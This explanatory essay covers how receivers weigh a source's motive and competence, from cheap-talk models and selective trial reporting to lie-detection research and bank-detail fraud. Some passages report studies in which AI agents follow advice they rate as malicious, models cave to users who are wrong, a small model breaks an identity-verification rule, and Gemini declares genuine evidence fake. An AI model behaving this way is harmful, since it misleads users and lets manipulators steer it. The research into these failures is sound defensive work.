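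Timing may also explain much of the difference between the two tests. NewsGuard uses claims it has already identified as false, and a chatbot that searches well can often find a refutation. Full Fact asked its first questions while the claim was spreading and before its refutation was published. Full Fact's questions also relied heavily on images, which a chatbot may be unable to open from a link, while many of NewsGuard's were about political narratives that some chatbots refuse to comment on.

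## The motive to mislead

A liar who knows what the receiver expects can choose a story with low surprisal. A notice that a bank statement is ready makes good bait for a fraudster because real banks send such notices every month.

Deceiving someone well takes knowledge and skill, so competence helps a source mislead as well as inform. A receiver therefore has to judge a source's motive separately from its competence. Even a perfect track record may be little help if the source never had a reason to lie before.

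### How much an interested source can convey

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a receiver can learn from an informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's. They modeled "cheap talk", messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot check.

Suppose a car needs repairs worth anything from $0 to $1,000, with every amount equally likely. A mechanic knows the amount and advises the owner, who then decides what to spend. The owner wants to spend exactly what the car needs, but the mechanic wants her to spend $100 more. Each one's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the difference between what she spends and what that person wants her to spend. If she believed his exact figures, he would add $100 to each. She would learn to subtract $100, he would add $200, and so on, so exact figures cannot stay credible.

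A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the mechanic says "minor" if the car needs less than $300 of work and "major" if it needs more. The owner then spends the average for that category, which is $150 or $650. If the car needs $200 of work, the mechanic would like her to spend $300. That is closer to $150 than to $650, so he has no reason to exaggerate. If the car needs exactly $300 of work, he would like her to spend $400, which is halfway between $150 and $650, so the line between "minor" and "major" has to fall at $300.

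The table shows the most the mechanic can convey. The last column is the root-mean-square difference between what the owner spends and what the car needs.

| Extra spending the mechanic wants | Most categories he can use credibly | Owner's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Exact figures | $0 |
| $10 | 7 | $57 |
| $50 | 3 | $126 |
| $100 | 2 | $176 |
| $250 or more | 1 | $289 |

The owner learns less from the mechanic as their interests diverge. In the last row she learns nothing, because what he says doesn't depend on the state of the car, though it may still sound reasonable.

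Nobody is fooled in this model, because the owner knows how much extra the mechanic wants and allows for it. Real senders can hide their interests, though, and an owner who didn't know about the $100 would overspend by that much every time.

### Misleading with true statements

A sender can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to report. Suppose a drug trial gives a positive result 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. An independent laboratory runs one trial, planning to report the result either way, and gets a positive. The likelihood ratio is 16, which would raise a 10% prior that the drug works to 64%.

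Now suppose the drug's manufacturer runs 20 trials and reports one positive result if it gets any. The manufacturer is almost certain to get one if the drug works, but it still has a 64% chance if the drug is useless. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so the same prior rises only to 15%.

The manufacturer's report can match the laboratory's word for word, and both are true. No test of the sentence, whether for surprisal, style or accuracy, can distinguish them, because the difference is in the trials the manufacturer left out. A receiver who knew there had been 20 trials, and that the company would have announced every success, could treat a single success as strong evidence that the drug doesn't work.

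In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues measured how selective publication affected the apparent results of 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and three appeared with results that matched the regulator's judgement. So 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the regulator considered only 51% of all the trials positive. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had turned them down, so the motive for the selection is unclear.

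### Judging by manner and wording

Most people try to catch liars by watching how they behave, and they do it badly. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo published a statistical meta-analysis of earlier studies, covering 292 groups of judges. Average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best group reached 73%. The judges recognised 47% of lies but also mistook 39% of true statements for lies, so a verdict of "lie" had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

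One reason is that liars and honest people behave similarly. Another meta-analysis, led by DePaulo in 2003, found no behaviour strongly and consistently related to lying. People also differ more in how honest they look than judges differ in how well they detect lies, so a liar who looks honest can fool even good judges.

Programs that look for lies in written text have often seemed to do better. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspected that these programs were picking up quirks of particular datasets. They had people write persuasive arguments in German or English about claims such as "camels store water in their humps", and counted an argument as deceptive if the writer did not believe it. Whether the claim was true made no difference, so someone who believed that the humps store water but argued that they store fat was counted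 as deceptive despite being right.

Earlier research had linked lying to cues such as fewer first-person pronouns and less detail about time and place. In the three new datasets, none of these cues had a statistically significant correlation with deception. Some did in four older datasets, but the correlations were weak and weren't always consistent. A score for "authentic" style correlated with honesty in two of the older datasets and with deception in the other two.

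The same happened with classifiers. On one of the older datasets, a language model trained for the task scored close to 0.8 on average F1, where guessing scores about 0.5. On the new datasets, every type of classifier scored near 0.5. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. When one model wrongly called a deceptive text truthful, its stated reason was often the text's accuracy or honest tone.

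These writers had little at stake, and a lie told in court may leave more traces than theirs. The largest models in the study, GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, are now old. But a better model would help only if the wording contained traces of the deception, and a writer with time to revise can remove many of them, as attackers who write readable poison do.

### Judging by incentives and context

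Being bad at detecting lies may matter less than it seems, because most statements are honest. The communication researcher Timothy Levine started from this premise in his 2014 truth-default theory. He argues that people believe others by default and start to doubt only when something prompts them. If 90% of statements are honest, someone who believes everything is right 90% of the time, while someone with the average skill in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis is right about 60% of the time.

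Levine's list of prompts for suspicion includes an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest manner, a warning from someone else, and a story that contradicts itself or the known facts. In 2010 he and his colleagues tested the effect of motive by showing people interviews about cheating in a game. Viewers believed confessions more readily than denials, whether or not they were true, presumably because an innocent person seldom has a reason to confess. In other experiments, Levine's group found that people mostly told the truth when it served their purpose and lied when it didn't.

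In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) tested how well people can detect lies if they know the speaker's incentive. They first made 32 students watch a clock for 15 minutes, which the students hated. Each student then had to describe a school course as one they had liked or disliked. Half could leave at once if they lied but had to watch the clock for another 15 minutes if they told the truth, and the other half faced the reverse. All 32 chose the option that let them leave. Other students then watched videos and judged who had lied.

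| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The speaker, without sound | 51% |
| The speaker, with sound | 58% |
| The instructions that set the incentive | 97% |
| The instructions, then the speaker with sound | 99% |
| The instructions, then the speaker without sound | 76% |

In the last condition, the judges had a nearly perfect clue but made it much less useful by combining it with a worthless one. They judged that 29% of the honest speakers were lying, although they had just seen those speakers receive a reason to be honest.

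The 97% figure shows that people can use an incentive that perfectly predicts lying, but real incentives rarely do. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2016), which combines data from 90 experimental studies, reports that people lie surprisingly little even when lying would pay. An incentive also gives no clue if liars and honest people share it. A murder defendant, to use Bond and colleagues' example, has a strong reason to deny the crime whether or not he did it, so his denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

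Incentives are still harder to fake than manner. Speakers can rehearse their expressions and polish their wording, but they have much less control over who pays them, what they stand to lose and what other people know. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked people in 2002 how they had discovered a real lie, most mentioned other people's information, physical evidence or a confession, and few mentioned the liar's behaviour.

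### Working out what an adviser would say

To use an incentive properly, a listener has to ask what the adviser would have said if the truth were different. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, turned this into a calculation. The adviser in their model combines two rewards:

combined reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × adviser's own reward

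λ measures benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish adviser to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The probability of a recommendation is proportional to e raised to the power β × (expected combined reward), where a higher β means the adviser more reliably picks the most rewarding option. The listener then uses Bayes' theorem to infer the quality of the option from the adviser's recommendation.

In a simplified case, a listener has to choose between credit cards A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. The better card is worth 1 to her and the other 0. An adviser, whose advice she would normally follow, recommends A and may receive a bonus, also worth 1, if she takes it. With β set to 4, the probability that A really is better is as follows.

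| Adviser | No bonus | Bonus for A |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger (λ = 0.3) | 77% | 54% |
| Friend (λ = 0.8) | 96% | 92% |

With the bonus, the stranger would have an 83% chance of recommending A even if B were better, so the stranger's recommendation is almost worthless as evidence. The friend's chance would be only 8%. Laplace's witness with a stake in number 79 lost credibility for the same reason as the stranger.

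*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* tests the model on people. In the first experiment, 626 participants judged advice about credit cards, houses or medicines. The credit card advice came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would receive a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Higher incentives made people trust the advice less, but this effect was weaker for closer advisers. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.94 to 0.99.

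But a much simpler rule, benevolence minus incentive, fitted the individual answers about as well. The second experiment, with 555 participants, linked the adviser's reward to the listener's, so the simple rule and the rational model predicted different results. For example, the adviser and the listener would now split the bonus for the credit card. The simple rule still predicts that a higher bonus lowers trust, but people trusted the advice more when the bonus was higher, as the rational model predicts. The participants seem to have considered how the incentive affected the advice, instead of lowering their trust in anyone who stood to gain.

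### Do language models take account of motive?

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the number of blue and yellow circles in a picture, then saw another player's number and could revise their guess. The models moved less towards a number the other player had offered as advice than towards that player's real answer, seen in secret. They also moved less when the players were competing.

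The second experiment used the adviser scenarios from the studies of people. Ten language models rated each adviser's benevolence, the value of the incentive and the quality of the option. Wu and colleagues then compared the quality ratings with those the rational model predicted from the other two ratings. The correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four leading models of the time. It was lower for three models trained to reason at length: 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

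The third experiment replaced the short scenarios with transcripts of 300 real YouTube sponsorships, with the product names removed. The correlations for three models fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence telling the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. The models' ratings also matched the rational model less closely for longer transcripts, which suggests that the extra text interfered with them. The correlations may also have fallen because every speaker had a sponsor, so incentives varied less than in the scenarios and left less variation for the ratings to track.

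In *Beyond Skepticism*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe similar experiments in which language tutors with different aims recommend translations. They report that prompts based on a model of the tutor's intentions raised the correlation with a rational model to 0.937, compared with 0.911 for GPT-4o without them. But all 30 comparison figures in that test, three for each of ten models, match those in Wu and colleagues' second experiment to three decimal places. Different tasks are very unlikely to give 30 identical results, so the reported improvement is not reliable evidence.

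*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of motive, with the adviser's competence held constant. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, worked as agents on 24 tasks that involved finding a safe download among malicious websites, picking the best offer from listings that included a scam, or choosing the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 advised them and had the right answer every time. The researchers told it to help the agent in one condition and to mislead it in the other.

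The agents succeeded about 71% of the time without advice. Helpful advice raised this by 20 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 41. Yet when asked to rate the advised actions from −1 to 1, the agents gave an average of 0.54 when the advice was helpful and −0.47 when it was malicious. They could often recognise bad advice but followed it anyway, just as other models adopted puzzle solutions they could recognise as invalid. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust, which may come from training models to please users. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which compares motive ratings by people and by five models, describes a bias that could contribute.

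Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a reminder that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a "vigilance harness", a program that queries the model three separate times. The first query extracts the action the adviser wants, the second gets a rating of that action without including the adviser's argument, and the third gets the action the agent would take by itself. The ratings raise or lower a trust score that starts at 0.5. If the adviser and the agent disagree, the agent follows the adviser only if the trust score is higher than the agent's own estimated success rate. The table shows approximate success rates, calculated from the average changes.

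| Safeguard | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Reminder | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

On these averages, the harness keeps less than 3 of the 20 points gained from good advice, although Robinson and colleagues write that it largely keeps this benefit. The harness protects agents mainly by making them ignore the adviser. Under the formula, an agent with a success rate of 70% will prefer the first suggestion to its own choice only if the suggestion is rated about 0.9 or higher, and two of the three kinds of task allow only one choice.

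Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, designed a test that separates this kind of general resistance from real discrimination. They asked seven models questions and kept those that a model answered consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. A simulated user then argued for a different answer, which was wrong if the model had been right and right if the model had been wrong. The researchers measured sensitivity as

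d′ = z(rate of giving in to a right user) − z(rate of giving in to a wrong user)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A model that gives in to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.7. So does a model that gives in to 98% and 64%. The second is far easier to push around, but both are equally good at distinguishing the two kinds of user.

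Two versions of GPT-6 did best, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models stayed below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 gave in at least 96% of the time when the user was wrong. Stronger wording made little difference. Citing a textbook that the model couldn't look up made five models more likely to give in and four worse at telling when the user was right, even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, which gave an extra clue to any model that could recognize the real ones.

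Basta and colleagues point out that people can make claims about themselves whether or not they are true, so these claims carry little information when the speaker's and listener's interests may differ. This problem is known as cheap talk. They also gave the models a customer-service task in which they could change a user's account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never broke the rule in 960 conversations each. The smallest Ministral model broke it in 36% of conversations in which an unverified user claimed authority. Most models were much harder to manipulate when they had a clear rule and a check that the user couldn't fake.

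When models were told to change an answer only for reasons that held up when checked, they mostly just changed their answers less often. When users claimed authority, the instruction cut the rate at which Llama accepted their wrong answers from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate at which it accepted their correct answers from 99% to 38%.

### Is it a fallacy to consider motive?

Logic textbooks warn against rejecting a claim because of who makes it. A drug may work even if the person praising it sells it. By this argument, a receiver should look at the evidence and ignore the sender's motives.

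That is good advice when the sender provides an argument that the receiver can check. If an engineer publishes a calculation showing that a bridge is safe, her salary has no bearing on whether the calculation is right. But if she just gives her word, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely she would be to say the bridge was safe if it weren't, and her motive affects that likelihood.

The objection is right that it is a mistake to treat a motive as evidence that the claim is false. If a salesman would praise a car whatever its condition, his praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a buyer who thought the car 70% likely to be sound should still think so afterwards. Interested parties also often tell the truth, since people with good products have as much reason to praise them as people with bad ones. The experiment with shared bonuses showed that a reward can even be a reason to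 trust an adviser more, if the adviser earns it only when the listener benefits.

### What can offset a motive

The risk of being caught can make a lie not worth telling. A lie that would earn a seller $1,000 but cost her $5,000 if exposed is profitable on average only when the chance of exposure is below 20%. Claims that are easy to check are therefore more credible than vague ones, even before anyone checks them. A warranty also makes a seller's claims more credible, because it costs more to offer on a bad car than on a good one. An attacker who plants a false anonymous page has almost nothing to lose, unlike an established newspaper, which risks its reputation when it prints a falsehood.

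Statements against the speaker's own interest can deserve more belief than statements from someone with no interest at all. Suppose the stranger with a bonus for card A recommends card B. In the same model, B is then 90% likely to be the better card, compared with 77% for a card recommended by a stranger who has no bonus. If the stranger had recommended A instead, A would have been only 54% likely to be the better card. But the listener had only a 9% chance of hearing B recommended, so that recommendation has a surprisal of 3.4 bits, compared with 0.1 bits for a recommendation of A. A filter that discounted statements with high surprisal would therefore give more weight to the less reliable recommendation.

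The listener still has to judge the speaker's interests correctly. Some innocent people confess to crimes to protect a relative or to end an interrogation, and anyone who assumes that only guilty people confess will believe them. A seller may also admit to a scratch on the door in the hope that the buyer will then believe her about the engine.

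## Surprise as a reason to check

Nobody can check the source, evidence and motive behind every message, so a receiver needs some way to choose which messages to check. Surprise is better suited to making that choice than to deciding what is false. If a surprising message turns out to be true, a receiver who checked it has lost some time but has not rejected a true report.

In Hugo Mercier's theory of open vigilance, people first compare a message with their existing beliefs, and a mismatch gives them a reason to check it further. Mercier calls this comparison plausibility checking in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). People resist a message that fails it, but a trusted source or a good argument can still persuade them to accept the message.

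### How readers notice a conflict

In 1991 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people initially accept every statement they understand, and that rejecting one takes a second, effortful step. In his experiments, people read made-up statements about things such as an imaginary animal called a "glark", and a screen showed which ones were false. Those distracted by another task later tended to remember false statements as true.

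In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) object that nobody has prior beliefs about glarks. They ran a similar experiment with statements about the real world. A second task still made people worse at recognising false statements when their beliefs about the subject were weak, but not when they were firm.

They then tested whether readers notice falsehood when they have no reason to look for it. Students saw three-word German statements, one word at a time, and judged whether a given word was spelled correctly. The truth of the statement was irrelevant to the task, but it affected how quickly they answered. The table shows the average response times from the last experiment, in which each word appeared for 0.3 or 0.6 seconds.

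| | "Yes", spelled correctly | "No", misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | 697 ms | 758 ms |
| False statement | 912 ms | 790 ms |

False statements slowed people's "yes" answers, even to questions about spelling. Richter and colleagues had matched the true and false statements for how closely their words were associated, so association doesn't explain the delay. They did not match them for surprisal, and the last word of a false statement is usually harder to predict. But unpredictability alone should slow "yes" and "no" by similar amounts. False statements slowed "yes" by 215 milliseconds and "no" by only 32.

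Readers have this quick reaction when a statement conflicts with their beliefs, which may be false. *More than true or false* describes a similar experiment with debatable statements, such as the claim that the internet has made people more isolated. Statements that readers disagreed with interfered with their judgements about grammar, much as false statements had interfered with judgements about spelling.

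Readers also miss conflicts with things they know if the relevant knowledge doesn't come to mind easily or they aren't fairly sure of it. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* (Wertgen and Richter, 2020) mentions studies in which people read a story containing an obvious falsehood, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Some of them later gave the false answer in a general knowledge test, even though they had known the correct one before reading the story.

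### From the conflict to the source

A conflict is more useful if it makes the reader look at who is speaking. In *Readers' use of source information in text comprehension*, Jason Braasch and colleagues tested whether it does by tracking the eyes of French students as they read two-sentence news stories. In one version of a story, an art critic says the audience cheered a new show at the Paris opera, and a lighting technician says half the audience went home before the intermission. In the other version, the critic says the audience booed, which fits the technician's account.

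When the two accounts conflicted, readers looked at the words "art critic" and "lighting technician" more often and for longer. They also mentioned more sources in their summaries and remembered more of them later. Neither claim about the opera is odd by itself, so the readers were responding to the conflict between them.

*The Discrepancy-Induced Source Comprehension (D-ISC) Model* reviews similar results with longer texts. In one study by Kammerer and colleagues, German students read two web pages about a fictitious sports supplement, one of them from an organization with a commercial interest. When the pages disagreed, the students spent longer on the "about us" information, which led them to a possible motive. They also found the commercial page less trustworthy than students did who had read two pages that agreed.

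Agreement has the opposite effect. In another experiment in the review, American students read several texts about social media, some of which made the same argument. They remembered the shared arguments better than the others but were worse at remembering who had made them. This is a serious weakness in using surprise as a prompt for checking, because readers will also remember the source of a false message less well when the message fits what they already believe.

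The studies in the review used blunt contradictions, and readers may overlook subtler ones. If one text calls for cutting CO2 emissions and another says not to worry about greenhouse gases, only a reader who knows that CO2 is a greenhouse gas will see the disagreement. Noticing it may not help if the texts don't name their sources, because readers then tend to invent a link between the two claims or weaken one until they seem consistent.

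### Contradicted or merely unexpected

Two experiments seem to give conflicting results about what happens when a credible person says something implausible. Wertgen and Richter had people read stories in which an expert or a non-expert claimed, for example, that the Atlantic is the world's biggest ocean. Readers slowed down more when the expert said it. In a separate experiment, readers rated both the statement and its source lower when the source was the expert.

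An earlier study by Foy and colleagues, which Wertgen and Richter describe, found the reverse. When someone at a party said that there were wolves in the yard, readers slowed down less if the speaker was sober than if the speaker was on drugs. One study varied expertise and the other trustworthiness, but a simpler explanation may be that readers already knew one of the claims was false. They know that the Pacific is bigger than the Atlantic, so an expert who denies it has made a strange mistake. They don't know what is in the yard, so a sober witness gives them a good reason to believe there are wolves there, even though wolves would be unexpected.

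A contradiction is evidence against a message only to the extent that the belief it contradicts is well founded. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions denies something the receiver believes. The denial is 19 times as likely if her belief is false as it is if her belief is true. She may feel equally surprised whether she was 99.9% or 90% sure beforehand, but she should still be 98% sure in the first case and only 32% sure in the second, where she should probably change her mind.

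A report can be unpredictable without contradicting anything its readers believe, as when it gives the winning number in a lottery.

### When surprise becomes the verdict

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early version and told it the date, but the model disputed that it was 2025. In a post quoted by *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Karpathy says he showed it articles, images and search results, and it accused him of generating them with AI. It called real Wikipedia entries fake and claimed to see "dead giveaways" of AI generation in genuine pictures.

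Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model found the date and apologised. According to BusinessGhana, the model wrote, "My internal clock was wrong," and its training data ended in 2024.

The model had some reason to be cautious before it could search. Everything it had seen came from Karpathy, who could have faked all of it. If the only possibilities were that it was 2025 or that he would fake whatever he needed, another article from him would have been about equally likely either way, so it would have done little to help the model decide between them. The search results were better evidence because he did not control them.

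A cautious model would have said that it could not confirm the date. This model instead declared the evidence fake, then found flaws in real pictures to support that conclusion. It also started from a poor estimate of what was likely. People always use a model after its training data ends, often a year or more after, so a date in the following year should not have been very surprising. The date was much more likely to be real than to be part of an elaborate forgery by a user with nothing to gain from it.

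Gemini 2.5 had made the same mistake. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user says they shared a security camera picture and the model told them the year on it was wrong. The user played along. The model eventually accepted that the information came from 2025, but not that the current year was 2025, and concluded that the user was sending messages back to April 2024.

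Access to search does not always solve the problem. Users of the forum LessWrong reported that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes doubted its search results. In examples from February 2026, its visible reasoning treated genuine news results as satire, simulated data or part of a test, although its final answers were usually reasonable.

These are individual observations, so they can't establish how often models reject evidence this way, and nobody measured the surprisal of the evidence they rejected. The rejections may also have other causes. Karpathy thought his version might have had an outdated system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Others have suggested that training on many artificial tasks leads a model to expect tests, or that training it to resist planted instructions makes it wary of anything strange.

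A model with a training cutoff should expect the world to contradict it, and more often as time passes. Suppose it was 99% sure who held a certain office when its training data ended. If 2% of such offices change hands each month, then after 14 months it should be only about 75% sure that the same person holds the office. If a source that is right 95% of the time then reports a change, the model's confidence in the old answer should fall to 13%. A model that still starts from 99% will end up 84% sure of the old answer, and will probably tell the user that the source is wrong.

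### The cost of doubting everything

A receiver who has been fooled may decide to be more suspicious in general, which makes true messages less persuasive as well as false ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects in 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most participants saw two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging the news or stories about misinformation. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

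The table shows how the posts changed American participants' ratings compared with a control group. A dash means no statistically significant change.

| What participants saw | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself | −0.37 | – |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | −0.10 |
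| Stories about misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| The same, noting that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Ordinary news stories about misinformation reduced belief in true statements almost as much as in false ones. Only the two kinds of fact-check clearly improved discernment. In Poland, no intervention clearly improved it, and the ordinary stories about misinformation made it worse. In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a significant effect. The changes had disappeared when Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later.

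Even an intervention that improves discernment can do more harm than good if false items are rare. For example, if someone reads 95 true statements and 5 false ones after seeing the first kind of fact-check in the table, their ratings of the false statements fall by a total of about 1.8 points on average, and their ratings of the true statements fall by a total of about 10. A point of misplaced belief may do more damage than a point of misplaced doubt, but it would have to do nearly six times as much for the fact-check to help this reader on balance.

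Researchers can easily mistake general doubt for discernment if they ask only about false items. Suppose people judge a set of headlines before and after a lesson on misinformation. A hit is a true headline they call true, and a false alarm is a false one they call true. The last column gives d′, the measure of sensitivity that Basta and colleagues used to test whether models could tell users who were right from those who were wrong.

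| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| After, with more doubt | 63% | 23% | 1.1 |
| After, with better discernment | 80% | 23% | 1.6 |

In both of the last two rows, people believe far fewer false headlines than before. In the middle row, though, they have only become more willing to say "false", and they stop believing as many true headlines as false ones.

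This distinction changed how researchers assessed Bad News, an online game in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves. Early studies reported that players trusted fake headlines less afterwards. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham re-analysed the data with a method that separates discernment from the tendency to say "false". In most of the experiments, the game had made players more likely to say "false" without improving their discernment. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* applied the same kind of analysis to new data and reached a similar result.

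One clear exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, in which discernment improved noticeably. But everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, and the second set may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, reversed the order of the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in discernment or in the tendency to say "false". The sample was too small to detect a very small benefit, and a few other recent experiments report small improvements.

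Telling a language model to be careful can have the same drawback. Pradhan and Goley found that an instruction to verify statistics lowered most models' trust in both valid and invalid figures. Checking a message gives the receiver new information about it, which a general warning does not. But checks take time and money, so the receiver has to decide which ones are worth doing.

### When a check is worth making

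Suppose that a receiver will act on a message unless a check shows it to be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that it is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on it if so, *d* the chance that the check would reveal the error, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the receiver pays *c* and still suffers the loss if the check misses the error, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

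p × L × d > c

This assumes that the check never rejects a true message. If it might, the receiver should add the expected loss from such mistakes to *c*.

Surprisal does not appear in the rule. A surprising message can have a high *p* if it contradicts something the receiver has good reason to believe, but a large *L* can justify checking even an unsurprising message.

Suppose a company's accounts department receives two messages. In one, a colleague remarks that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. In the other, a regular supplier emails to say that it has changed banks and would like the company to pay the next invoice, for $40,000, into the new account.

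The email probably has low surprisal, because companies do change banks and send notices worded like this one. To estimate *p*, suppose that in a given month one supplier in 500 changes banks and writes to say so, and that fraudsters send a convincing imitation in the name of one supplier in 5,000. That makes ten genuine notices for every fake, so the probability that this one is fake is 1 in 11, or about 9%. These figures, like those for the wombats, are invented.

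| | Wombat droppings | New bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the message is wrong (*p*) | 30% | 9% |
| Loss from acting on it if it is (*L*) | $1 | $40,000 |
| Chance that a check reveals the error (*d*) | 90% | 95% |
| Expected saving from checking | $0.27 | about $3,450 |
| Cost of checking (*c*) | $2 | $10 |

Before anyone checks, the remark about wombats is more likely to be wrong than the email is to be fraudulent, although the remark is in fact true. Nobody in accounts needs to look it up. The email is probably genuine but still needs a check, because with these costs a phone call would be worthwhile even if only one such request in 3,800 were fraudulent.

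The rule also applies when a receiver is about to reject a message. Then *p* is the probability that the rejection is wrong, and *L* is the harm a wrong rejection would do. A chatbot that finds a report of a president's capture incredible should consider how likely its information is to be out of date, and a web search takes very little effort. Surprise is a good reason to search in such a case, because it shows where the present may differ from the old training data.

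### The bank details

Surprise will not prompt anyone to check the supplier's email, so the company has to judge the email by its source, whether it agrees with other evidence, and the motive behind it.

Even if the supplier has sent correct invoices for ten years, that doesn't show that the supplier wrote the email. A fraudster can use an address that differs from the supplier's by one letter, or break into the supplier's real mailbox and reply within an existing conversation. In the second case, the address, the signature and the earlier messages are all genuine.

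An attached letter on the supplier's headed paper supports the email, but whoever wrote the email could also have made the letter. The company's own records are better evidence. They show the old account and perhaps the country where the supplier banks. The best check is to call the supplier on a number the company had before the email arrived. A number in the email may lead to the fraudster, and so may a reply if someone else controls the mailbox. If a reply would expose the fraud only 1% of the time, the expected saving falls from about $3,450 to $36.

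The sender of a false notice would gain $40,000, and people do act on such incentives. In 2023 the FBI received 21,489 complaints about frauds using hijacked or imitated business email, with reported losses of $2.9 billion. A fraudster would write much the same email as an honest supplier, so the wording barely changes the odds that the notice is genuine.

Suppose an employee makes the call and the person who answers confirms the change. If the call would miss 5% of frauds, the probability of fraud falls from 9% to about 0.5%. The expected loss on an invoice of this size is still about $200. A second check costing $10, such as a one-dollar test payment that the supplier has to confirm, is worthwhile if it would catch more than 5% of the frauds the call missed.
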